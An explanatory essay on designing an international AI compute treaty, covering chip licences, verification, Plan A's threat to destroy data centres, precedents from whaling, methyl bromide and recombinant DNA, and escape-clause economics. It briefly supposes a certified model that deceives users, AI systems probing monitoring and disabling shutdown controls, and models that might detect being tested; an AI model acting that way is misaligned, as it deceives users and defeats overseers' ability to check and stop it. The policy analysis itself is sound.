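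The length of the licence determines how quickly a decision takes effect. Heron's cluster can perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a week. If licences last a week and the treaty body withdraws permission just after a renewal, Heron can still perform more than half of the 10²⁶ FLOP allowed by the example's ceiling. With daily licences, it could perform less than a tenth. With shorter licences, however, a fault at the licensing office would also shut down data centres sooner, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

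The signing keys can be distributed to match the voting rule. If every licence needs signatures from both the US and China, neither can raise the ceiling alone, and either can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Governments could instead let any ten of fifteen key holders approve a licence, so that a sudden refusal by one country would do less damage.

A licence that counts operations doesn't distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions. The remote governor in Aguirre's Keep the Future Human would collect data on what the chips are doing before granting more computation. The treaty in If Anyone Builds It lists cruder restrictions on the connections between chips, the speed of their calculations or the number formats they use. Owners might apply these through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, so that a data centre could serve existing models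 but would struggle to train a large new one. An unlock would lift these restrictions at one approved site. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance by any method, the chips would have to stay switched off.

Very little of this exists yet. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports on an Nvidia tool that would check the location of chips operated by cloud companies outside the US. Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which could usually show that a chip was in the wrong country but not which building it was in. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't limit what it computes.

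The tools for checking what work a chip is doing are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville). A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology in Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and later develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips.

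The first rise after a halt is harder to verify than the halt itself. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes checking that chips only run permitted models from checking that training stays within an agreed number of FLOP. The second kind of check would allow some training to continue, but is arguably more demanding. A treaty that began with a complete halt might therefore be unable to raise its ceiling even with a convincing safety case, because inspectors couldn't confirm that companies would stop at the new one.

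### What remains after permission ends

Suppose the treaty body certifies Heron and, two months later, testers find that it deceives its users. The body can withdraw the certificate, order the company to stop using the model and let the chips' licences lapse. Inspectors can watch the company delete the weights, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy. The engineers still know which methods worked, and their competitors know too if the engineers published them. Other developers may already have trained smaller models on Heron's answers.

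Withdrawal would still limit a model's use, because a large model can do little without many chips. If inspectors control nearly all the big clusters, a hidden copy of Heron could serve few users and do little research. Undoing a rise therefore depends mostly on controlling hardware, and gets harder as chips spread.

Whether a rise could be undone also depends on how broad it was. If the rise was a certificate for one system, inspectors have to deal with one company and a set of weights in known places. After a general rise, dozens of companies might train models at the new level, some with poor security, and those models would all still exist after a later cut. This is a good reason to certify a few systems first and raise the general ceiling only after watching them for some time.

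If Anyone Builds It requires a state that leaves the treaty to give 12 months' notice and, under the agency's supervision, to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A government that leaves because it thinks its supreme interests are at stake may well refuse. The other parties could then use sanctions, cyberattacks or military force against the hardware, which the treaty allows as a last resort, so the withdrawal rule depends on their threat to do so.

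### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

Plan A builds that threat into the location of the data centres. American companies put almost all their new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and Chinese companies put theirs in Canada. American chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need them from the US. If China detected that the US had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and move to seize or destroy the data centres. Plan A predicts that the US would destroy its own chips before letting China capture them. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

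The arrangement is central to the plan because the stock of chips keeps growing while capability is held back. Forethought bases its projections on the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. It calculates that if the deal failed in 2033, with a hundred times more compute, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, with ten thousand times more compute, the explosion would take less than a day.

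Destroying the chips would remove much of this danger if it happened in time, but Forethought doubts that it would. Detecting a violation might take days, which the violator could spend copying weights and new methods to a safe place. The violator might also have used millions of expert-level AI systems to find weaknesses in the monitoring, disabled the shutdown controls in advance and prepared troops to defend the sites. A third power could make the chips even harder to destroy. If Europe reached the frontier and put some data centres near the US and others near China, the US couldn't destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help.

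Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here discourage China from destroying American data centres, since the US would then destroy China's. China might also end up weaker than before. Both countries would keep some chips in storage outside the arrangement, in proportion to their shares before the deal, so destruction would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

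*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite concern, that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, or an unstable president might do so on impulse. The two criticisms are compatible. A government could be tempted to trigger the destruction when it suited its interests, yet hesitate when experts gave an ambiguous warning, so the threat would be weakest in the case where the plan needs it.

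Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would end the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Both governments would also have to trust AI with the decision, under a treaty meant for a period when they can't fully trust AI.

Forethought's main alternative is to limit the number of chips and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. It argues that this keeps more options open, because governments could build more compute if they later needed it but would be very reluctant to destroy vast data centres they had already built. However, better algorithms leak easily to secret projects and can't be recalled, and they may produce models whose reasoning is harder to read. Forethought leans towards this approach but isn't sure that it is safer. Plan A's supplements accept that building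 so many data centres makes sense only if verification and the threat of destruction are both reliable. Neither exists today, so a treaty signed soon would have better reason to keep the stock of chips small until governments had tested both.

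## What happened when earlier bans allowed for exceptions or later relaxation?

Governments and scientists have imposed strict limits before while leaving a way to ease them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to cut commercial catches to zero and promised to review the decision. That limit is still in force. The Montreal Protocol banned most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries from 2005, but exempted uses that had no good substitute. The main exemptions shrank to almost nothing in about a decade. In 1974 biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments until they could judge the danger. The rules on gene splicing had lost most of their force by the early 1980s.

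### Whaling: a scientific condition and a political vote

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments, regulates whaling under a 1946 convention. Its binding rules are in a document called the Schedule, which members can change only by a three-quarters vote. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". Members promised to keep the limit under review on scientific advice and to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990. They did not specify what result would allow commercial whaling to resume, and the zero limit would continue if they did nothing.

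A state could avoid the limit by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Japan later withdrew its objection under American pressure. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection.

The commission's scientists spent more than eight years on a new method for setting safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a limit from past catches and surveys of the whale population, and gives a lower limit when the surveys are less certain. It allows no catch from a stock that seems to have fallen below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested the method in computer simulations with various errors in the data.

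In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members accepted that the procedure for calculating safe catch limits completed the main scientific part of the work. But they barred its use until they had also agreed on an inspection scheme and written all the rules into the Schedule. They had good reason to do so, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches on a large scale, including catches of blue and right whales. The scientists could show that a catch limit was safe, but not that whalers would keep to it. An AI treaty faces the same problem, because certifying that a higher capability cap is safe does not verify that developers keep to it.

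Governments then negotiated over inspection for twelve years. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* records disputes about how many observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, who should pay, and how to limit the animals' suffering. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a compromise package. Some members objected to linking the adoption of the inspection scheme to lifting the zero limit, so finishing the scheme would not have settled whether the limit would be lifted.

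Japan forced a vote in 2005 on a text that would have lifted the limit. The text needed 39 of the 52 votes cast and got 23, with 5 abstentions. A year later the working group reported an impasse. Talks on a wider bargain failed in 2010. Japan said it had agreed to cut its research quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but that other members insisted on a date for ending its Antarctic hunt.

The scientists had only partly met the condition. The chair's 2004 proposal acknowledged that they could so far recommend catches for very few species and areas. But better science would probably not have been enough to change the limit, because several governments opposed commercial whaling whatever the size of the stocks, and they needed only a little over a quarter of the votes to keep it in place.

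Japan tried again in 2018 with a plan to allow catches from abundant whale stocks. The plan needed 51 votes but received 27, with 41 against and 2 abstentions (The Maritime Executive, *IWC Rejects Japan's Commercial Whaling Bid*, 2018). At the same meeting, members voted 40 to 27 for a declaration reaffirming the moratorium (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018*, 2018). In December Japan announced that it would leave the commission. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the commission had never properly considered changing the catch limit, despite its obligation to do so by 1990.

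The zero limit has remained in force since Japan left the commission. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a way to resume commercial whaling. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that the proposal was withdrawn on the last day.

### Permits that governments granted themselves

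The 1946 convention also exempts scientific research. Article VIII lets any government give its nationals a permit to kill whales for research, on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The commission's scientists may comment on a permit beforehand but can't block it. Japan began its Antarctic research hunt in the 1987/88 season, right after it stopped commercial whaling there, and the convention allowed it to sell the meat.

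The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists every declared catch up to 2022. Adding up its entries gives these totals for the main ways around the zero limit:

| Route | Period | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's research permits | 1987–2019 | 17,637 |
| Norway, under its objection | 1986–2022 | 16,127 |
| Japan and the Soviet Union, under their objections | First two years | 11,575 |
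| Iceland, under its reservation | 2006–2022 | 1,454 |
| Japan, commercially, after leaving | 2019–2022 | 1,136 |

Whalers caught about 48,000 whales through these routes in 37 years, compared with nearly 70,000 in a single year in the 1960s. Whaling has stayed far below its old scale despite the exceptions. Catches had already fallen a long way before 1982, partly because there were fewer whales left, so the moratorium explains only part of the decline.

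Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice in May 2010. In March 2014, the court held that the scientific purpose of a state's whaling permit "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", according to the court's summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The court asked whether the programme's design, especially the number of whales killed, was reasonable for Japan's stated aims, not whether the research was good or important.

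Japan had more than doubled its target for minke whales to 850 a year, although the new programme's aims overlapped heavily with the old one's. It rarely came near the target, taking only 103 in the 2012/13 season, but never revised its plan. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives. The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

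The ruling stopped the Antarctic hunt for one season. Japan then started a new research programme there and killed 333 to 335 whales in each of the next four seasons, more than in any of the four seasons before the ruling. The court had ruled only on the earlier programme. It left the exemption in place, and each government still judged its own permits.

Japan hunted whales in the Antarctic under the research exemption and stopped only when it left the whaling convention, so whales in the Southern Ocean did better after it left. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) commits the country to hunting only in its own waters and setting its catches by the procedure that the commission accepted in 1994 but never used. Japan's total catch fell from 640 whales in the 2018 seasons to about 300 a year.

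### Methyl bromide: exemptions that had to be renewed

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pumped into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Millers and food companies also fumigated buildings and stored food with it. The gas damages the ozone layer, and in 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase it out. Developed countries had to cut production and consumption from their 1991 levels by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003 and 100% in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015.

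The parties also agreed that a "critical use" could continue if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Applicants also had to reduce emissions, use existing stocks first, and show that they were working on alternatives.

A government nominated uses on behalf of its farmers and companies. A technical committee reviewed each nomination and recommended an amount, and the parties then decided, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2* sets out. A draft handbook from the Secretariat made the nominating government responsible for giving the committee enough information. The ban applied if the government could not show that a use was critical.

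The permissions were narrow. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* lists exemptions for 2005, each covering one crop or use in one country for that year. Belgium received 0.18 tonnes for chicory and 0.63 tonnes for asparagus plants, and Australia 35.75 tonnes for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to growers.

At first the exemptions were very large. In March 2004 developed countries received more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and that November they received over 2,600 more, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2004). For 2006 the parties agreed to over 11,700 tonnes, and provisionally to another 3,000. The additions for 2005 went to other countries as well as the US. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) lists extra production and consumption of 1,074 tonnes for Israel and 464 for Japan.

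The US was nevertheless by far the largest user. In *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004), Pesticide Action Network complained that American consumption would rise in the year of the ban, to 37% of its 1991 level. The phase-out limit for the previous two years had been 30%, so the US could comply with the treaty and still use more methyl bromide than it had been allowed the year before.

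After that the amounts fell every year. The parties authorised these critical uses for the US, rounded to the nearest 10 tonnes:

| Year | Tonnes | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,080 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% |
| 2008 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% |
| 2010 | 3,230 | 13% |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2012 | 1,020 | 4% |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% |
| 2014 | 440 | 2% |
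| 2015 | 380 | 1% |
| 2016 | 230 | 1% |

The European Union stopped using critical-use exemptions at the end of 2008, and the US requested none after 2016. A few other countries kept small exemptions for longer, and some developing countries applied for exemptions after their 2015 deadline.

Methyl bromide use fell mostly because growers and mills found substitutes. Growers switched to other fumigants, including chloropicrin and 1,3-dichloropropene, and used plastic films that held the gas in the soil, so they needed less of it. Some grafted their crops onto disease-resistant roots. Mills turned to heat or to another gas, sulfuryl fluoride. Each improvement then led to a lower limit, because exemptions expired after a year and the committee could ask why a farmer still needed the chemical when a neighbour had stopped using it. From 2005, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9* also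 required the committee to report how much governments had requested, been granted, and either licensed or used.

American farm businesses pressed for exemptions for methyl bromide, while other parties to the treaty and environmental groups resisted them (Morrissey 2006, *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, written for the US Congress). Strawberry growers in California and tomato growers in Florida argued that the substitutes cost more or worked less well. The US government supported them and sought more exemptions even after the main decisions. The parties held a special meeting in July 2005 to settle further exemptions, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists 437 tonnes for American peppers alone. The following month, the US environment regulator authorised another 611 tonnes for 2005 from existing stocks (EPA 2005).

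An American environmental group sued, arguing that the regulator had allowed more than the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that those later decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The parties could still hold the US to them diplomatically. But drafters of an AI treaty can't assume that every country's courts will enforce a cap set by a later vote against companies, unless national laws provide for it.

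The treaty also exempted the fumigation of traded goods and their packaging against pests. This exemption had no cap, and governments did not have to apply for it each year. Consumption under it stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses dwindled, and fumigating traded goods is now the main use of the chemical. The contrast is good evidence that critical uses shrank because of the annual applications and the cap as well as the technology, though substitutes for fumigating traded goods were also harder to find.

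### Recombinant DNA: from a halt to ordinary laboratories

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put such DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, survive in people and spread.

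In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. It was voluntary, but nobody is known to have broken it.

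About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched the precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. That ended the general pause after seven months. Almost nobody had measured the risks by then. The participants relied instead on the second of the letter's two conditions, that researchers have ways to contain the organisms, which they thought had now been met.

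In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good working habits.
- P2 added limits on who could enter and some protective equipment.
- P3 needed safety cabinets and air pressure that kept air from flowing out of the room.
- P4 was a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs, with airlocks and showers.

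The guidelines combined these with levels of biological containment. At the lowest level, researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been grown in laboratories for decades. The next level required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Putting random pieces of monkey or human DNA into bacteria generally required P4 with the weakened strain, or P3 with a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including the release of modified organisms into the environment.

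The NIH eased its recombinant DNA rules in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered many containment levels and let the NIH's director permit banned experiments case by case. A year later, most work with E. coli K-12 could go ahead at P1, so an experiment that had required a sealed facility less than four years earlier could now be done on an ordinary lab bench. By 1982 most K-12 work was exempt, and the remaining bans had become requirements for review.

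### The evidence for relaxing, and its critics

The case for relaxing the recombinant DNA rules rested mainly on K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli. Volunteers who swallowed it soon stopped excreting it, which suggested that it could not settle in a human gut. In June 1977 about fifty specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether inserted DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that it could not become an epidemic pathogen. A bacterium needs many properties together to cause disease, and K-12 had lost several. Participants at another meeting, in Ascot, England, in January 1978, concluded that handling viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself.

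Scientists also discovered in 1977 that animal genes are often split by stretches of DNA that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium would seldom make a working protein from such a gene by accident.

The NIH also tested the feared outcome directly by putting the entire DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory. Researchers reported in 1979 that mice that swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected.

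Two participants at Falmouth, Richard Goldstein and Bruce Levin, wrote to the NIH that the meeting had not settled whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to wild bacteria that do live in the gut. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the meeting had narrowed the question to epidemics and left out smaller hazards, such as infections among laboratory workers. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in 1979 that scientists had read the polyoma results too favourably, because some forms of the cloned viral DNA did infect mice after injection.

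Other critics distrusted the regulators, because the NIH paid for the research it was regulating and scientists filled nearly all the seats on its advisory committee. The government broadened the committee's membership in late 1978. By then companies were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and universities feared falling behind countries with looser rules. More than a dozen bills to regulate the research came before Congress in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed.

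The biochemist Erwin Chargaff made the broadest objection in 1976, writing that people can stop many dangerous activities but "cannot recall a new form of life". Nobody has yet documented the kind of outbreak that the pause was meant to prevent, so those who wanted to relax the guidelines appear to have been right about the main danger.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Commercial whaling | Methyl bromide | Recombinant DNA |
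|---|---|---|---|
| What would lift the limit | A scientific assessment, and later an agreed inspection scheme as well | Proof that one use had no feasible substitute | Better evidence about the hazard, or adequate containment |
| Who judged | Three quarters of governments voting; each government for its own research permits | A technical committee, then all the parties | The director of the funding agency, with a committee made up at first almost entirely of scientists |
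| How often exceptions were used | Every year | Every year, in falling amounts | Seldom for banned work; the NIH lowered the tiers for everyone |
| Did the limit hold? | Yes, though Japan left | Yes, about a decade late | For a few years |

Much depended on the default when decision-makers disagreed. For whaling, the catch limit stayed at zero. For methyl bromide, a farmer whose nomination failed had no permission to use it the following year. The burden of proof was on the applicant in both cases, but for recombinant DNA research this was true only at first. After the Falmouth meeting, people who wanted to keep a precaution increasingly had to name the danger it guarded against, and they could seldom name one that E. coli K-12 had been shown to pose.

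Pressure to relax a limit was strongest where people lost the most by keeping it, which depended partly on whether they had substitutes. Farmers could give up methyl bromide and still grow strawberries. Few people outside the whaling countries wanted whale meat, so most governments lost nothing by keeping the limit on whaling. Biologists had no other way to do what recombinant DNA allowed, and the method became more valuable each year.

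The limit on recombinant DNA loosened fastest, even though mistakes there could have been the hardest to reverse. If the whaling commission had allowed too large a catch, it could have cut the next year's limit and waited for the stock to recover, as long as it acted before too many whales were dead. Methyl bromide lasts less than a year in the atmosphere, so ending an exemption ends most of the harm fairly soon. A modified germ that could spread by itself might have been impossible to recall. The limit on recombinant DNA loosened because the scientists came to think that K-12 would not spread, not because they had a way to undo a mistake.

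### How far each case applies to AI

The whaling case suggests that a ceiling could stay in place long after developers had met its scientific condition. A government that opposes superintelligence on principle could keep asking for better inspection, and several of the AI drafts would let it block any increase with its veto alone. Drafters who want certification to work should therefore settle the inspection rules before the ceiling, or at least specify what happens if the talks stall.

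The whaling moratorium's survival is limited evidence that an AI ceiling would last. Japan gave up little money by waiting thirty years to leave, and did no great harm to anyone else when it left. A government that left an AI treaty might gain a decisive lead over its rivals and expose all of them to the risk they signed the treaty to avoid.

The whaling permits for research are the most direct precedent for an AI treaty. Many people would want the treaty to exempt safety research, which may need powerful models. If each government decided what counted as safety research, it could train a frontier model under that label, much as Japan supplied a market for whale meat under a scientific permit. A treaty could borrow the court's test and require the size of a training run to be reasonable for its stated research aim. But the court case took nearly four years, so an AI treaty would need someone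 to apply the test before the run began, with the power to refuse it.

An AI treaty could model its certificates on the exemptions for methyl bromide. Each certificate could cover one model and one use, state an amount of compute, and expire after a year unless the developer made its case again. This procedure would probably work best for commercial uses in which a weaker model can do nearly as well, because reviewers could point to the substitute. It would work less well when a company or government wanted the most capable system in the world, because a weaker model could not meet that goal.

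The risks from methyl bromide and AI also build up differently. A few hundred extra tonnes of methyl bromide did a little more damage to the ozone layer, so the parties could allow large exemptions in 2005 and tighten them later. But one mistaken approval of a dangerous AI model could do most of the harm at once, so starting with large exemptions and shrinking them would be a poor plan for AI, even though it worked for the ozone layer.

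The recombinant DNA case looks most like AI. The technology was new, the rules were tiered by estimated danger, experts judged work in their own field, and commercial competition arrived while the rules were still new. Companies' own AI safety policies have already loosened in a similar way. But the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. They had decades of knowledge about the K-12 strain of E. coli, and they could choose a weak host and make it weaker without spoiling the experiment. They could also put the combination they feared in a sealed laboratory and see whether it infected a mouse, and the bacteria could not detect that they were being tested.

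The closest equivalent for AI is containment that reviewers could already test for a small step above the ceiling. Developers would find it harder to copy the weakened host, because weakening a much stronger model enough to make it safe might also remove the abilities they wanted to study.

The good outcome in biology should therefore reassure an AI treaty body only a little. Scientists relaxed the rules through a process in which the regulator funded the work and the experts had a stake in the answer. The organisms seem to have been harmless in the way that mattered most, so nobody learned whether this process would have caught a dangerous one.

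## Would the unlock route erode the ceiling or keep the treaty alive?

An unlock route could weaken an AI treaty's ceiling, because companies would have a reason to press the reviewers who can raise it. It could also keep governments in the treaty, because a government that can hope for a higher ceiling next year has less reason to quit this year. Earlier agreements don't settle which effect is stronger. The rules on gene splicing soon loosened. The whaling limit held, but Japan left over it.

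### How approvals could wear a ceiling down

A company that applies for a certificate may have billions of dollars riding on the decision, while the people who would bear the risk live all over the world and mostly won't know about the review. The AI Futures Project thinks it is difficult to build an institution that withstands this pressure, and warns that a poorly run risk assessment system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. For example, officials might cite the certification process as a reason not to adopt a strict compute limit.

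Governments would add their own pressure. Forethought mentions that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to anything that threatened most of the economy. If the US and China each had a veto over certificates, they could also agree to approve each other's weak safety cases.

Each approval would then become a precedent. Suppose every panel accepts evidence 5% weaker than the previous panel did, because a refusal would seem unfair to the new applicant. After ten approvals the standard would be at 60% of the original, and after twenty at 36%, though no panel made a large concession. Anthropic's promise to pause weakened in a similar way over several revisions. But refusals would set precedents too. The AI Futures Project expects early slowdowns to make later ones easier, and a treaty body that turned down its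 first few weak applications would probably find it easier to turn down the next.

The unused chips and methods that build up under the ceiling, which Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, calls "dry tinder", also put it under strain. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year and better methods triple what each chip can achieve. The effective computing power available for training then grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. If the treaty then collapses, developers can use all of it at once. If the parties had instead let the effective computing power used in training triple each year, the jump after three years would be only eightfold.

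Regularly raising the cap therefore uses up some of the unused chips and methods that could allow a sudden jump in capability, but companies that expect a rise will also buy more chips and test more methods in advance. A government that broke Plan A could adopt every banned technique almost immediately, and the number of companies and countries able to do this would grow during the 2030s. Davidson worries that a government might break the deal simply because it feared that another was about to.

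How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the treaty. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could create a danger that didn't exist before. One commenter questions whether speed is the main cause of the danger, since people might know much more about alignment by the time a deal failed. The objection also applies more to Plan A's growing stock of chips than to unlocking itself. A flat halt that let companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms would build up more capacity for an intelligence explosion.

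An exemption for a joint international project could also erode the ceiling. The policy paper that accompanies Miotti's treaty includes such an exemption, and one critic argued that it faces a dilemma. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is surely safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the joint project can't cross it safely either. The cap exists because nobody, whether a company or an international consortium, knows how to build such systems safely.

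The dilemma is less convincing if risk is a matter of degree. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would cause one is about 40%. One consortium would have a 5% chance, or less if it no longer had to race. But the critic is right that the consortium would need to pass a safety test too. Its staff would also take home what they had learned, and governments would ask why their companies couldn't do what the consortium was already doing.

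### Why a treaty without exceptions might break sooner

The best-developed argument for flexibility comes from research on trade. Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a mathematical model to explain why governments would want one.

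Two governments in the model set trade barriers again and again. Both do better when both keep barriers low, but either can gain in the short run by raising its own. The size of this temptation varies, because an industry may suddenly press harder for protection, and neither government can predict the pressure it will face later. If any breach ends cooperation for good, quitting costs a government

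δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

where P is its average payoff per period when both cooperate, N is its average payoff when neither does, and δ is the weight it gives the next period compared with this one. With δ at 0.8 and cooperation worth 2 more per period, quitting costs 8. If the temptation in some period exceeds 8, the government quits, even though it would have preferred to return to cooperation later.

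An escape clause gives a government a third option besides obeying the rule or quitting. It can break the rule for one period, accept a known penalty and then return to compliance. Its partner tolerates this because it may need the clause too. The government obeys the rule when it would gain less from breaking it than it would lose through the penalty. When it would gain more, it uses the clause, as long as the penalty is smaller than the loss from quitting.

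To apply this to an AI treaty, suppose one state would gain anywhere from 0 to 10 by exceeding the cap in each period, with every value equally likely, and would lose 8 by quitting.

| Cost of the escape | Periods in which the state uses it | Periods in which the state quits |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | – | 20% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |

Without a clause, the treaty lasts five periods on average. With two such states, the chance that at least one quits in a given period is 36%, and the treaty lasts fewer than three periods on average. A clause costing 5 keeps both in the treaty indefinitely, but at least one of them is above the cap in 75% of periods. At a cost of 1, at least one is above the cap in 99% of periods, so the treaty survives but has almost no effect.

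The best penalty for using the escape clause in this example is just under 8, but drafters would not know that number. If they set the penalty at 7 and the state would lose only 6 by quitting, the state would never use the clause and would quit in 40% of periods. The loss from quitting isn't fixed either. A state loses less by leaving a treaty whose members are often above the cap, so a low penalty also makes quitting more attractive.

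American trade law gives some support to the idea that governments and firms use an exception more when it demands less of them. According to Rosendorff and Milner, American industries started 92 cases under the formal escape clause between 1975 and 1990, or about six a year. Between 1994 and 1999 they filed 77 antidumping petitions, about thirteen a year. These petitions accuse foreign firms of selling too cheaply, and the importing country does not owe the compensation that the escape clause requires. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, if an AI treaty had a demanding certificate and a loose exemption for safety research, most applicants would probably choose the exemption, as whalers chose research permits.

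Two further results would appeal to treaty drafters. First, a state voluntarily and publicly accepts the penalty for using an escape clause to keep its reputation, so no international police force has to impose it. The treaty body only has to confirm compliance and tell the other members. Second, escape clauses make agreements easier to sign. Governments fight harder over the opening terms when an agreement will bind them for a long time, and a clause that lets them adjust later lowers the stakes.

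*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies agreements in which each government privately knows how much pressure it faces. A government can therefore exaggerate its need for an exception, which is another reason to charge for one. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that models of caps and escape clauses miss important effects when they treat political pressure as independent of the rules, because lobbyists respond to them. In the example, suppose companies lobby harder because an escape clause exists, and the state's gains now range from 2 to 12. The state would then use the clause costing 5 in 70% of periods instead of 50%.

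### Why the argument is weaker for AI

One mistaken exception to an AI ceiling might be irreversible, whereas a country that protects its steel industry for a year does its trading partners limited harm, which mostly ends when the protection does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treaty's collapse starts a race with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that each use of the escape clause carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. Over 20 periods, a state with no escape clause almost certainly quits, so the total risk is about 30%. A clause with a penalty of 5 per use reduces the risk to 18%. If the penalty is only 1, the state exceeds the cap so often that the risk returns to about 30%. If each use carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, even the clause with a penalty of 5 would be worse than no clause, with a total risk of 40%.

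So the case for an unlock depends heavily on the risk of each approval. A good safety review lowers that risk, which a trade escape clause isn't designed to do. But the review also makes the unlock less reliable at keeping states in the treaty. A government under pressure from its steel industry can always accept the penalty and use the escape clause, while AI reviewers should refuse an unsafe system however badly a government wants it. Suppose that, when the pressure is greatest, only half of the systems a government wants to build are safe enough to certify. If reviewers judge correctly, the state still quits in 10% of periods, and they could reduce this to zero only by approving every system.

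Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as those from the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, have no escape clause of this kind. They expect such clauses where leaders are most uncertain about domestic pressure. An AI treaty would face commercial pressure like that on a trade agreement, but a breach could threaten the other parties' security, as in arms control. The trade results therefore can't be assumed to apply to it.

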